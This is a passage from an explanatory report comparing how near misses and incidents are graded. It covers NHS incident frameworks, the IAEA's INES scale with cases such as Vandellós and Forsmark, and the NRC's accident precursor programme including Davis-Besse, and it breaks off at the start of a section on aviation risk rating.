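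Critics doubted that the resulting investigations achieved much. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* describes complaints about quality, communication, learning, and reliance on root cause analysis. IHI objects to the term itself because it implies that an event has a single cause.

The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) replaced the old system. According to *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026), it was introduced in August 2022, and all NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, were required to follow it from autumn 2023. PSIRF has no general threshold of harm for an investigation, and it covers near misses. Each trust plans which kinds of incident to study, based on its own risks and what it still has to learn. A trust that has investigated ten similar falls and understands their causes can work on preventing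 more falls instead of investigating the next one.

Trusts must still investigate never events, and deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. The insulin overdose is on the never-event list, so it would get a full investigation whether it killed the patient or had no effect. A trust could choose whether to investigate the order that the nurse caught, or an overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point that left the patient alive but with brain damage.

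In that last case, patients and families may still want an investigation to explain what happened to one person, and hearing that the hospital already understands errors of that type is little comfort. The hospital could also be wrong about this, and a family has less ground to challenge its decision when no fixed level of harm entitles them to an investigation. England does keep a harm threshold for its duty of candour, the legal duty to tell patients or their families when care goes wrong and causes moderate harm or worse. But an explanation from the hospital may not satisfy a family that wants a full inquiry.

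The old threshold didn't guarantee families a proper role in investigations either. The Serious Incident Framework required hospitals to tell families promptly about an investigation, let them contribute to its terms of reference and give them access to the findings. *Powerless or Powerful* reports a gap between those intentions and what organisations did.

There is little evidence so far on whether the newer approach makes patients safer. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a comparison of investigation reports from mental health care, cites a review that found few studies linking such investigations to improvements that reduce harm. The case for PSIRF currently rests mainly on the failings of the system it replaced and the argument that repeating similar investigations wastes effort.

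In New Zealand, the Health Quality & Safety Commission's *Hospital and specialist services Severity Assessment Code (SAC) examples 2023* (2023) allows a hospital to change a rating after a review because of the harm the patient experienced, but not because of how many lessons the review produced. The views of patients and their whānau (extended family) must inform both the provisional and final ratings.

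## Nuclear events: partial credit for weakened defences

Unlike the NCC MERP index, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) considers how much protection remained when an event ended well. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the scale in 1990 to tell the public how serious a nuclear event was. It now covers civilian events involving radiation, from a reactor accident to a radioactive source missing from a hospital, but not deliberate harm or the exposure of patients during treatment. The current rules are in the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), which also supplies most of these examples.

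| Level | Name | Example | Criterion that set the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 | People and environment |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, USSR, 1957 | People and environment |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, US, 1979 | Radiological barriers |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 | People and environment |
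| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellós, Spain, 1989 | Defence in depth |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 | Defence in depth |
| 1 | Anomaly | A plant breaches its operating limits | Defence in depth |
| 0 | Below scale | A reactor shuts down normally after a fault | None |

The IAEA intended each level of the scale to be about ten times as severe as the one below. A rater grades the event on each criterion that applies, and the highest result becomes the rating.

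The first two criteria cover what the IAEA calls actual consequences. "People and environment" means radiation doses or, for large accidents, the amount of radioactive material that escaped. "Radiological barriers and controls" means damage or contamination inside a major facility. "Defence in depth" covers events in which protections failed but nothing worse followed. In Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?*, Cynthia Jones of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said this criterion concerns how the safety provisions worked and "how close the event was to causing a problem".

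The IAEA counts more things as actual consequences than a hospital does. Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 because the accident severely damaged the reactor core, and a melted core counts even if all the radioactive material stays inside the building. The IAEA also rates large accidents by the release of radioactive material instead of the dose people receive, so that a prompt evacuation, which can keep doses low, doesn't lower the rating of a severe accident.

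Most nuclear safety events are failures of equipment or procedure, and many have no consequences. The IAEA argues that if raters looked only at outcomes, all these harmless events would get a zero, and the public could not tell the worrying ones from the trivial ones. The scale therefore also considers defence in depth.

### How near the accident came

For a reactor running at power, raters judge how close an accident came by looking at which protections were left, whereas the US regulator calculates the accident's probability. The raters answer three questions.

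The first question is whether there was a real initiator, meaning an event that requires the safety systems to work. Losing electricity from the grid is an initiator, but finding a broken pump during an inspection is not.

Next, raters look up how often the plant's safety analysis assumes this initiator will happen. "Expected" initiators happen more than once in 100 years of operation, "possible" ones between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and "unlikely" ones no more than once in 10,000 years. On the IAEA's list for the most common kind of reactor, losing grid power is expected, a small leak of cooling water is possible, and a break in the largest cooling pipe is unlikely.

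Finally, raters judge the state of the safety function that the initiator challenges, or would have challenged. Cooling the fuel is one such function, and several separate systems may contribute to it. Its state can be:

- **Full:** everything provided for this initiator works.
- **Minimum required:** the plant's operating rules allow it to keep running in this state, possibly for a limited time.
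- **Adequate:** at least one system can still do the job, even if the plant no longer meets its operating rules.
- **Inadequate:** no safety system can do the job.

IAEA has one table for events with a real initiator and another for events without one. They are combined here.

| Safety function | Real initiator: expected | Real: possible | Real: unlikely | No initiator, but one was expected | None: possible | None: unlikely |
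|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum required | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adequate | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inadequate | 3+ | 3+ | 3+ | 3 | 2 | 1 |

"3+" means that an accident has happened, and its actual consequences may raise the rating further. Where the table offers a choice, the rater assigns the higher level if one more failure would have caused an accident, and the lower level if more protection than that remained.

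A rare initiator lowers the rating in the half of the table for initiators that didn't happen, because an accident was less likely, but it can raise the rating in the half for those that did. An unlikely initiator is rated Level 2 even if the plant copes with it perfectly, because defence in depth includes preventing such events, and that prevention failed.

The IAEA illustrates the method with a reactor that has four diesel generators in case it loses grid power, which is an expected initiator. The first three rows below are the IAEA's variants. The last two apply the same rating table, assuming that one diesel generator is just enough to cool the reactor and that nothing else can cool it.

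| What happened | Level |
|---|---|
| The grid fails and all four diesels start | 0 |
| One diesel fails a test while the grid and the other diesels are working | 0 |
| All four diesels turn out to have been unavailable for a month, but the grid never failed | Probably 3 |
| The grid fails and only one diesel starts | 3 |
| The grid fails and no diesel starts | 3 or higher, depending on the consequences |

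The month without diesels gets the highest rating that any harmless event can receive, although the plant ran normally throughout.

The categories are coarse, however. A grid that fails once a year has about an 8% chance of failing in a given month, while one that fails once in 50 years has about a 0.2% chance. A reactor on either grid would get Level 3, because both failures count as expected initiators.

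How long a defence was weakened usually doesn't affect the rating. Raters may consider a lower level if the period was very short compared with the interval between tests, but they don't have to choose one. In one of the IAEA's worked examples, ice blocked the water intake at a station with two reactors, and one reactor kept running for about an hour with none of its four backup generators available. The IAEA kept the rating at Level 3 because the chance of losing grid power was high. The reactor lost grid power 68 minutes after that hour ended, by which time two of the generators were back in service.

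The method can also count luck as protection. In another example, a tornado damaged a plant's power lines and the diesel generators failed to connect. Four hours later the plant lost all power for 30 minutes. IAEA rated the cooling "just adequate" because the loss of outside supplies was brief. Once a real initiator has occurred, "inadequate" means that there was an accident, so raters have to call the protection adequate in any reactor that avoids one, regardless of what prevented it. The generous description did not lower this event's rating, which was still Level 3.

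### Adding a level

The IAEA lets raters add one level if the event exposed any of three deeper problems: a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several pieces of equipment; poor procedures; or a poor safety culture. An event with all three still goes up by only one level, and raters must not add a level for something they have already counted.

The extra level can depend on how people behaved, even if they caused no danger. In one example, a diesel generator failed during a routine test. The plant's rules required workers to test the other two sets of safety equipment, but the workers didn't. Later tests showed that both sets had been working, so the basic rating was 0. The IAEA raised the rating to Level 1 because the workers had broken the rules without justification.

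Common-cause failures justify the extra level for a different reason. If one diesel generator fails because of a design error that all four share, the plant may have had much less protection than its designers thought.

The IAEA uses the same adjustment for defects that have not yet caused a failure, such as a crack in a pipe. (A well-known example is the corroded reactor lid that workers found at Davis-Besse, Ohio, in 2002.) The rater first finds the level the event would have had if the part had failed, then lowers it according to how likely the failure was. There is no formula for this, so the rater uses judgement. In one example, an emergency cooling line had a tiny leak. A full break would have been an unlikely initiator with all protections working, which gives Level 2. The IAEA lowered this to Level 1 because the pipe had only leaked, then raised it back to Level 2 because the other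 lines had similar defects.

### Forsmark and Vandellós

The IAEA lists the 2006 event at Forsmark in Sweden as Level 2. One of the IAEA's worked examples does not name the plant but closely matches what happened there.

Errors during a test caused an electrical fault that disconnected the reactor from the main grid. The voltage inside the plant rose to about 120% of normal, which disabled two of its four uninterruptible power supplies. Without these, two of the four emergency diesels could not connect to the equipment they were supposed to power. The reactor shut down as it should, and the remaining half of the emergency cooling system was more than enough to keep the fuel under water. But the operators lost many of their control room readings and took about 20 minutes to restore power to the affected equipment by hand.

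The basic rating for these events was Level 1. An expected initiator had actually occurred, and the plant's rules allowed two of the four sets of equipment to be out of service for a limited time, so the table gives Level 1 or 2. The IAEA chose the lower level because all the cooling equipment was available once somebody switched it on. It then added a level because the surge could easily have disabled all four power supplies.

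IAEA also rated the weakness that the event had revealed. If the same surge had come with a complete loss of outside power, all four diesels could have been left running but unable to connect. Operators would have had about 40 minutes to find a way to connect them by hand. IAEA judged this just adequate and chose Level 1, although its own rule assigns Level 2 when protection against an expected initiator is just adequate. The final rating would have been the same with either level.

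The judgement about the operators mattered more, because if 40 minutes was too short for them to respond, the safety function was inadequate and the rating should have been Level 3. The real operators took 20 minutes, but two of their four power supplies were still working. If all four had failed, they would probably have had even fewer instruments to rely on.

Vandellós came much closer to an accident. *Lecciones aprendidas del Accidente de Vandellós I* (Cid, 2019), a presentation for Spain's nuclear regulator, describes how a turbine failed on the evening of 19 October 1989 and started a fire fed by 24,000 litres of oil. The operators shut the reactor down, but its fuel kept producing heat. Four steam-driven blowers carried this heat away by pushing carbon dioxide through the core. The fire damaged cables and stopped two of the blowers.

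One blower would have been enough if water was reaching the heat exchanger. But the plant was losing the compressed air that controlled its valves, and the water valves closed. Staff went into the reactor building and operated them by hand, while smoke filled the control room and the number of alarms froze the main computer. The gas pressure in the reactor reached 29.7 bar. Safety valves would have opened at 30.1 bar and released the gas.

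The fire also damaged joints in the seawater pipes, and about 4,000 cubic metres of water collected in the buildings. The fire and flooding disabled two of the three cooling systems. The pumps supplying water for the third kept running with their motors half submerged because the electrical connections were at the top. There was no fuel damage and no release of radiation.

Cid gives the official rating as Level 3. Spain must have applied it retrospectively, since INES did not exist until 1990, but the current table gives a similar rating of Level 2 or 3. IAEA tells raters not to treat a fire as the initiator. The initiators here were the shutdown and the partial loss of gas flow, both on its "expected" list for gas-cooled reactors, and the cooling was adequate.

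Level 3 is the better rating because one more failure could have stopped both running blowers. The argument for Level 2 is that the reactor needed only one of them, but both depended on the same failing air supply and on pumps standing in seawater, so they were hardly independent. The financial loss does not affect the rating. A record kept by the Clean Hydrogen Partnership, an EU research body, lists the damage from what appears to be the same fire as $100 million.

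### The cap at Level 3

Level 3 is the highest rating for an event with no actual consequences, however close it came to an accident. Raters may give such an event Level 3 only if one more event, such as a further equipment failure, would have caused an accident. This is essentially the National Academy of Engineering's strict test for a near miss.

The cap is lower at facilities where the worst possible accident is less severe. If that accident would be Level 3 or 4, a harmless event there can't be rated above Level 2. If it would be Level 1 or 2, the cap is Level 1. For example, a research reactor of 1 megawatt or less contains too little radioactive material for an accident above Level 4, so its near misses can't be rated above Level 2.

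Raters therefore have to consider potential consequences. They judge what could physically happen at that type of facility if every relevant protection failed, and assign it to one of three broad bands, without having to settle on a worst credible outcome for each event. The IAEA makes one allowance for likelihood, which is that raters should generally assume only one person receives the highest dose in an accident that exposes workers.

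The cap's main advantage is that it lets the public tell near misses from accidents. Anyone who hears that an event is rated Level 4 or above knows that radiation seriously harmed somebody, a significant amount of radioactive material escaped, or a facility was seriously damaged. If Vandellós had been rated Level 5, people might reasonably have assumed that its core had melted as well.

The disadvantage is that a reactor one failure away from a meltdown ranks below an accident in which radiation kills one person, which the IAEA puts at Level 4.

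A rough calculation shows when this ordering is wrong. Suppose only one protection remains and it fails one time in 100, about what the IAEA expects of a safety layer at facilities other than operating reactors. Since each level is meant to be ten times as severe as the one below, a 1% chance of an accident should be rated two levels below the accident itself.

| Accident that one more failure would cause | Level after allowing for a 1% chance | Highest level INES allows |
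|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Level 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Level 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Level 7 | 5 | 3 |

By this measure, the cap is about right for a near miss that could have become another Three Mile Island, but two levels too low for one that could have become another Chernobyl. It is also too low if the last protection was in poor condition. For example, if the half-submerged pumps at Vandellós had a one in ten chance of failing, even a potential Level 5 accident would justify a Level 4 rating.

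This calculation measures risk, however, and the IAEA designed INES for communication. The IAEA warns against using the scale to compare the safety of plants or countries, or to decide how to respond to an emergency. The cap seems reasonable for telling the public what happened. A regulator would be making a mistake if it used INES levels to decide which events to investigate, because an accident that injured one worker could take priority over another event like Vandellós.

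The cap also does not separate harm from near misses at the lower levels. In one IAEA example, someone took a radioactive source from a closed hospital, and one of the people exposed lost a finger. That event is rated Level 3, the same as Vandellós, where nobody received a harmful dose. The number of Level 3 events therefore does not show how many people were hurt, and the same is true of Western Australia's top grade for hospital incidents.

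The IAEA partly deals with this by telling countries to say clearly when an event had no consequences for people or the environment. Countries also record the basis for each rating on a form they share with one another, but that part of the form is not meant for the public. A better solution would be to publish the criterion with the number, for example "Level 3 for defence in depth".

### A scale based on releases alone

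In *Nuclear accidents*, the British geophysicist David Smythe objects to INES for almost the opposite reason. He wants to grade accidents only by how much radioactive material they release into the air. He proposed the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale in 2011, after Fukushima received the same Level 7 rating as Chernobyl, although he considered Fukushima clearly less severe.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, gives the formula:

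M = log₁₀(20R)

R is the release in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity, after converting each substance to the amount of iodine-131 that would do the same harm. A release of 5 terabecquerels has a magnitude of 2, and one of 50 has a magnitude of 3. Like the Richter scale, Smythe's scale has no upper limit and allows decimals.

INES is less precise than a continuous scale, which would distinguish Chernobyl (8.0 by Smythe's estimate) from Fukushima (7.5), a threefold difference in the amount released. Sorkhabi (2012), in *Gauging nuclear disasters*, calls INES "not very quantitative" and adds that accidents are often rated long afterwards.

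Smythe applied the scale to 33 accidents and found that four had released at least 100 times as much radioactivity as any of the others: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym. Smythe concludes that a catastrophic accident happens every 12 to 15 years, while the two Level 7 accidents in 60 years suggest one every 30 years. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also found a cluster of four outlying accidents using Smythe's measure.

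The result depends heavily on Three Mile Island, which Smythe puts at 7.9, almost level with Chernobyl. Official US accounts describe the release there as almost entirely noble gases, which count as effectively zero in the IAEA's conversion table. Smythe believes the US government and courts suppressed evidence of the accident's severity, and cites research that found more cancer downwind. A statistical test for outliers can't settle this dispute, because it assumes the release estimates are correct. Without Three Mile Island, Smythe's catastrophes are the same three accidents that INES puts at Level 6 or 7, so the two scales differ much less than the headline frequencies suggest.

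A release-only magnitude scale cannot rate a near miss such as Vandellós, which released nothing, because zero has no logarithm. IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) lists the coverage of near misses among the benefits of INES. Smythe dismisses "defence in depth" as a euphemism for the failure of safety systems. The complaint about the wording is fair, but a release-only scale would leave those failures out.

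Smythe accepts that an accident's magnitude does not determine its harm, just as a large earthquake in a remote area may do little damage. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* compares replacing INES with Smythe's scale to replacing the Mercalli scale, which grades earthquakes by their effects, with the Richter scale. But seismologists still report both intensity and magnitude, because the two measure different things. Nuclear regulators could likewise publish the size of a release next to the INES level.

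### The unfinished revision

The current manual appears to be the 2008 edition, which IAEA published in 2009. IAEA (2018) reported that delegates from 51 countries had reviewed a draft replacement that April. The draft took account of Fukushima, updated the terminology and technical data, and added a chapter on communicating with the public. The announcement did not mention any change to the rules on defence in depth or to the cap at Level 3.

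IAEA does not appear to have issued the new edition. The passages on INES in *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), IAEA's annual report to member countries, mention 22 ratings in the year to June 2025 but no new manual. IAEA could have published one since, but on the available evidence the 2008 tables and the cap still apply.

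## Reactor precursors: the probability that an accident would have followed

INES gives a reactor with no working diesels the same level whether its grid fails every year or once in 50 years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Accident Sequence Precursor programme separates such cases by estimating how likely an event at an American nuclear plant was to end in core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to break down. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method and lists the most serious events since 1969.

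The programme rates how close an accident came, but not how bad it would have been. Core damage is the only outcome in the calculation, so a melted core that stays inside its building counts the same as one that contaminates a region.

### Davis-Besse, 1977

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve that supplied water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times to release pressure, then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators thought the system had plenty of water and shut off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and its core was not damaged.

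An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues early in 1978 that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake. The company had still not sent other plants new instructions when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another of its reactors, on 28 March 1979. That reactor was close to full power. These operators also cut back the emergency water, more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve, and about half the core melted.

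The NRC later put the chance that the 1977 event would lead to core damage at one in 1,000. A single accident can't show that this was too low. But the figure covers only what might have happened at Davis-Besse that day, not the chance that the same valve would stick at another plant running at full power. A regulator deciding whom to warn would need to know both.

In 1978 a review committee recommended that NRC analyse precursors with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study, which had calculated accident probabilities by tracing chains of failures. According to the National Academy of Engineering, NRC set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and released the first major report in 1982. The official inquiry into the accident also called for systematic study of operating experience across the industry.

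### Two ways to calculate the probability

If an initiator occurred, such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given the initiator and whatever else had failed. If they find a weakness but no initiator occurred, they calculate how much the weakness increased the probability of core damage over the period it lasted. When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly while some of its equipment is out of order, they do both calculations and keep the higher result.

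The NRC has a computer model of each plant that includes the events that could start an accident, the equipment and operator actions that could deal with them, and how often that equipment and those actions fail. Analysts change the model to match what happened at the plant and run it again.

A simple case needs only one line of arithmetic. Suppose that all of a reactor's emergency diesels are out of order for a month, that the grid fails 0.03 times a year, and that there is a 0.1 chance that nothing else copes:

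0.03 × 1/12 × 0.1 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

That is one chance in 4,000. (Strictly, analysts subtract the risk the reactor would have run that month with working diesels, but this is much smaller.)

NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the thresholds. A weakness is a precursor at 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. Any event is an "important" precursor at 10⁻⁴ and a "significant" one at 10⁻³. The table shows variations of the invented example.

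| What happened | Calculation | Probability of core damage | NRC's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diesels out for an hour | 0.03 × 1/8,760 × 0.1 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | None |
| All diesels out for a day | 0.03 × 1/365 × 0.1 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | Precursor |
| All diesels out for a month | 0.03 × 1/12 × 0.1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Important precursor |
| The same, but the grid fails once a year | 1 × 1/12 × 0.1 | 8.3 × 10⁻³ | Significant precursor |
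| The grid fails while all the diesels are out | 0.1 | 0.1 | Significant precursor |

The last three events would probably all get Level 3 on INES, although their probabilities differ by a factor of up to 400. The month on the more reliable grid falls well short of what NRC calls "significant". INES gives it a high level because so little protection was left, while NRC also considers that the grid probably wouldn't fail that month.

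NRC's result depends directly on how long the weakness lasted, which is often uncertain. If a diesel passes its test on 1 June and fails the next one on 1 July, it could have broken at any time in between. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, has rules for estimating the duration. If the diesel probably broke as workers shut it down after the first test, analysts count the whole month. If it deteriorated gradually and nobody can tell when it stopped being usable, they count half. In either case, they add the repair time. They usually count no more than a year, even for a design fault as old as the plant.

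### Why equipment that worked gets no credit

The handbook calls its central rule the "Failure Memory Approach". Analysts treat equipment that failed during the event as failed, and they give equipment that worked or was not needed its normal probability of failing. If the grid fails and three of four diesel generators start, the calculation still includes the possibility that those three would not have started.

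Analysts need some rule like this because no accident happened, so the probability of one, given everything that did happen, was zero. To get any other answer, they have to disregard part of what they know. NRC has them disregard the successes, so luck doesn't lower a plant's estimated probability of an accident. By the same rule, they would still assign the usual 10% chance that somebody was on the pavement under the crane, even though it was empty.

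The NRC treats operators' actions the same way. If an operator stopped a leaking pump just before it would have destroyed itself, analysts include the chance that the operator could have arrived too late. They also account for any mistakes or difficulties staff had during the event. INES is more lenient because luck can count as protection.

The rule matters most when several pieces of equipment could fail for the same reason. In one of the handbook's examples, a plant has three diesels. In the model, the chance that a shared cause disables all three is normally about 0.01%. Once one diesel has failed, the chance that a shared cause also disables the other two is about 0.39%, 37 times as high, because whatever broke the first may also affect the others.

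Plant owners often respond by testing the other diesels to show that they work. NRC gives no credit for this. Even after one failure, the others will nearly always pass, so analysts would expect a pass whether or not the shared weakness exists. Counting it as proof of safety would remove from the estimate the small chance that the diesels fail together, which may account for most of the risk.

That argument is persuasive for a routine test, but weaker if an inspection shows that the other diesels don't contain the faulty part. The handbook allows an exception where differences in the equipment rule out a shared cause. Such cases should be extremely rare, according to the handbook, because poor maintenance can damage different parts in different machines.

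### Davis-Besse, 2002

The same Ohio plant later had one of the most serious American precursors since Three Mile Island. Control rods move in and out of the reactor vessel through metal tubes in its lid, called nozzles. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes the lid's steel if it leaks through a cracked nozzle.

In August 2001, after cracks turned up at other plants, NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a shutdown planned for the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

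In March, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity about the size of a football beside it. Acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a stainless steel liner less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure at that spot. The liner was not designed for that purpose and had begun to bulge. Staff had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid two years earlier but had not cleaned all of them off.

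If the liner had burst, cooling water would have poured into the building around the reactor. Emergency pumps would have replaced it with water from a tank, then drawn the spilled water from a sump in the floor and pumped it back to the reactor. But investigators found that debris could have clogged the sump's screen, and that the high-pressure pumps might have broken down while recirculating the water.

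NRC estimated that these weaknesses together raised the probability of core damage by 6 × 10⁻³, or about one in 170. No event since 1985 has a higher figure. NRC's inspection programme normally grades each failing by the plant's owner separately, whereas the precursor programme counts all the faults present at the same time, whatever their cause. At Davis-Besse, the defects in the emergency cooling made a burst lid more dangerous.

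Lists of nuclear events usually put the corrosion at Level 3 on INES. That is plausible under IAEA's rules for defects that have not yet caused a failure, because if the lid had burst and the emergency cooling had not worked, which was in doubt, the accident could have been Level 4 or 5. The hypothetical month without diesel generators would probably be Level 3 too, although by NRC's method the corrosion was 24 times as likely to have led to core damage.

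The plant stayed closed for two years. FirstEnergy paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine and later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements to the agency.

### Precursors today

The NRC has identified 57 significant precursors. Forty of them date from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s and three from the 1990s. The only one since then is the corrosion at Davis-Besse, a plant that accounts for seven of the 57.

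For more recent years, the programme deals mostly with much smaller probabilities. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports that owners filed in 2024. A first screening removed 141, and analysts identified nine precursors among the remaining 24. A tenth came from an inspection. Six of the ten involved emergency diesels or their supporting equipment. One faulty part at Susquehanna, Pennsylvania, accounted for two of those six because it affected two reactors.

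NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. It found no statistically significant trend in the overall rate within that decade, though it did find a decrease for one type of reactor. It concludes that owners are managing risk effectively. But with about seven precursors a year, a moderate change in either direction would be hard to detect. Diesel failures may be getting worse. They caused 16 precursors in the latest three years, matching the record from 1990–92, when the country had more reactors.

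The number of precursors is also a poor measure of the total risk. Two events, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the decade's combined probability of core damage. On average, each carried 67 times as much risk as one of the other 72, so a year with one such event could easily be more dangerous than a year with ten ordinary precursors.

Even the threshold for counting an event as a precursor varies between plants. When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, NRC sets the threshold at 10⁻⁶ or at the probability that an accident would follow a permanent loss of the plant's main cooling-water supply or of the condenser that removes its waste heat, whichever is higher. The aim is to exclude routine shutdowns. But in 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford, Louisiana, with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, did not count because the plant's threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, while a loss of grid power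 at South Texas counted at 4 × 10⁻⁶.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June 2026. NRC told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear power plant in fiscal 2025 met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", a category that includes significant precursors.

### What the plant models leave out

A probability of 6 × 10⁻³ can be no better than the plant model used to calculate it, even though it looks more precise than "Level 3". Most of the NRC's models still don't include fires or floods that start inside a plant. Analysts can add a fire that happened, but if they find a broken pump that would have mattered only in a fire, they usually have to estimate the extra risk from other studies or by judgement.

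The highest probability on the NRC's list is 0.4, for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. An engineer using a candle to check for air leaks set fire to electrical cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling, and its operators kept the core cool with pumps intended for other purposes.

The models have also changed. NRC added earthquakes to all of them by the end of 2017 and high winds by 2020, so a weakness found today can score higher than the same weakness would have in 2010. Before 1992, analysts used simpler calculations that may have overstated some risks. But the early screening usually ignored a failure if backup equipment remained, so NRC thinks it undercounted precursors in the 1970s and 1980s. NRC considers the long-term fall in precursors large enough to indicate a real improvement in safety, but part of any change may come from changes in method.

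Organisational causes are harder to include. The models have probabilities for individual mistakes, such as failing to open a valve, but not for management failings, such as putting off inspections. According to the handbook, the models capture such influences only approximately, mainly through the probability that several machines fail for the same reason. That probability covers only similar equipment within a group, such as a plant's diesel generators, because modelling failures that spread between different systems is beyond current practice.

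At Davis-Besse, the same management was responsible for the lid, the sump and the pumps. The calculation included the defects that investigators found, but it could not account for others that a neglectful owner might have left elsewhere. INES allows for this crudely by adding a level for poor safety culture.

Uncertain inputs can also change an event's category. For the month without diesels, suppose the grid might fail anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1 times a year, and the chance that nothing else copes is between 0.03 and 0.3. The accident probability would then range from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low for an important precursor, to 2.5 × 10⁻³, which is a significant one. NRC tells analysts to identify the main uncertainties and, where possible, test how much they matter. But its annual table gives one number for each event, or just the colour of an inspection finding. White, the most common colour,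 covers everything from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. A range next to each number would show readers which differences between events are meaningful.

### Adding precursors up

Core damage is too rare for its frequency to be measured directly, but adding up the probabilities from precursors might give an estimate. Ten events, each with a one in ten chance of core damage, should produce one accident on average. The National Academy of Engineering says the programme's main focus was the combined risk from all the country's reactors, and NRC's report on the precursors of 1980 and 1981 included an estimate of the industry's average frequency of core damage.

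The historical list appears to support this. The probabilities for the 41 significant precursors from 1969 to 1979 add up to 1.0 expected accidents, and one accident occurred in that period. That was Three Mile Island, which the list omits because the core was damaged. The probabilities for the 16 precursors since 1980 add up to 0.06, and no American power reactor has had a core-damage accident in that time.

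The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The chance of exactly one accident in the earlier period would still have been 22% if the true expected number had been 0.3, and 15% if it had been 3. Two events also account for 0.7 of the 1.0: the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco, California, after which operators were slow to restore cooling. The total would be very different if NRC had misjudged either of them.

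The rule about successes also makes the sum include some risks twice. If reactors lose grid power 1,000 times, and the diesels fail one time in 100 and the last backup fails one time in ten, there will be one accident on average.

| Outcome | Number of events | Probability assigned to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diesels work | 990 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.99 |
| The diesels fail and the last backup works | 9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
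| Both fail | 1 | An accident, so not a precursor | – |

The precursors add up to 1.89 expected accidents, nearly twice the true number, because the calculation counts the danger of a diesel failure twice. It includes the chance of a failure when the diesels work, and the failure itself when they don't. Adding the diesels that workers find broken while the grid is running would count the same danger a third time.

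The thresholds exclude low-probability events, which offsets some of this, as does anything the models leave out, but these errors may not cancel out. The probabilities are more useful for ranking events than for calculating an accident rate, because two events analysed with the same model share many of its errors. The NRC publishes a yearly index of the combined risk from precursors, but advises using precursor data as only one input to any conclusion about safety trends.

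## Aviation: the accident that could have happened and the barriers that were left

International air law classes the most alarming near misses as "serious incidents". Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, defines these as incidents whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. A note to the definition explains that they differ from accidents only in their result. The 1999 near-collision over China would plainly qualify.

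The definition sets no minimum probability. American nuclear analysts can calculate such a probability because they have a computer model of every plant. An airline has no equivalent model of its flights, and its safety staff may have thousands of reports to sort, so they need a quicker method.

### Severity of what?

The usual quick method is a matrix of severity against likelihood. *Operational Risk Assessment* (Nisula, 2009) explains why airline safety staff found it unsatisfactory. Nisula, a manager at Airbus, was presenting the work of ARMS (Airline Risk Management Solutions), a group of safety specialists from airlines, maintenance organisations and air traffic control.

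The presentation uses an invented example in which a single-aisle aircraft with 110 passengers almost runs off the end of the runway on landing because a maintenance error has weakened its brakes. The only damage is a few burst tyres.

The matrix has no rule for choosing which severity or likelihood to rate. A rater could grade the severity of the burst tyres, of a slow overrun with some injuries and perhaps a few deaths, or of a crash that kills everyone. They could also assume a fuller aircraft or a more dangerous airport. The likelihood could be that of the same maintenance error, another near-overrun or an actual overrun.

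Adding up the scores can also count frequency twice. Suppose a rater scores each event as its severity multiplied by the number of similar events that year. Ten events of severity 1 then score 10 each, or 100 in total. If there are 20 such events the following year, they score 20 each, or 400 in total. The total has quadrupled even though the number of events has only doubled.

### The ARMS method

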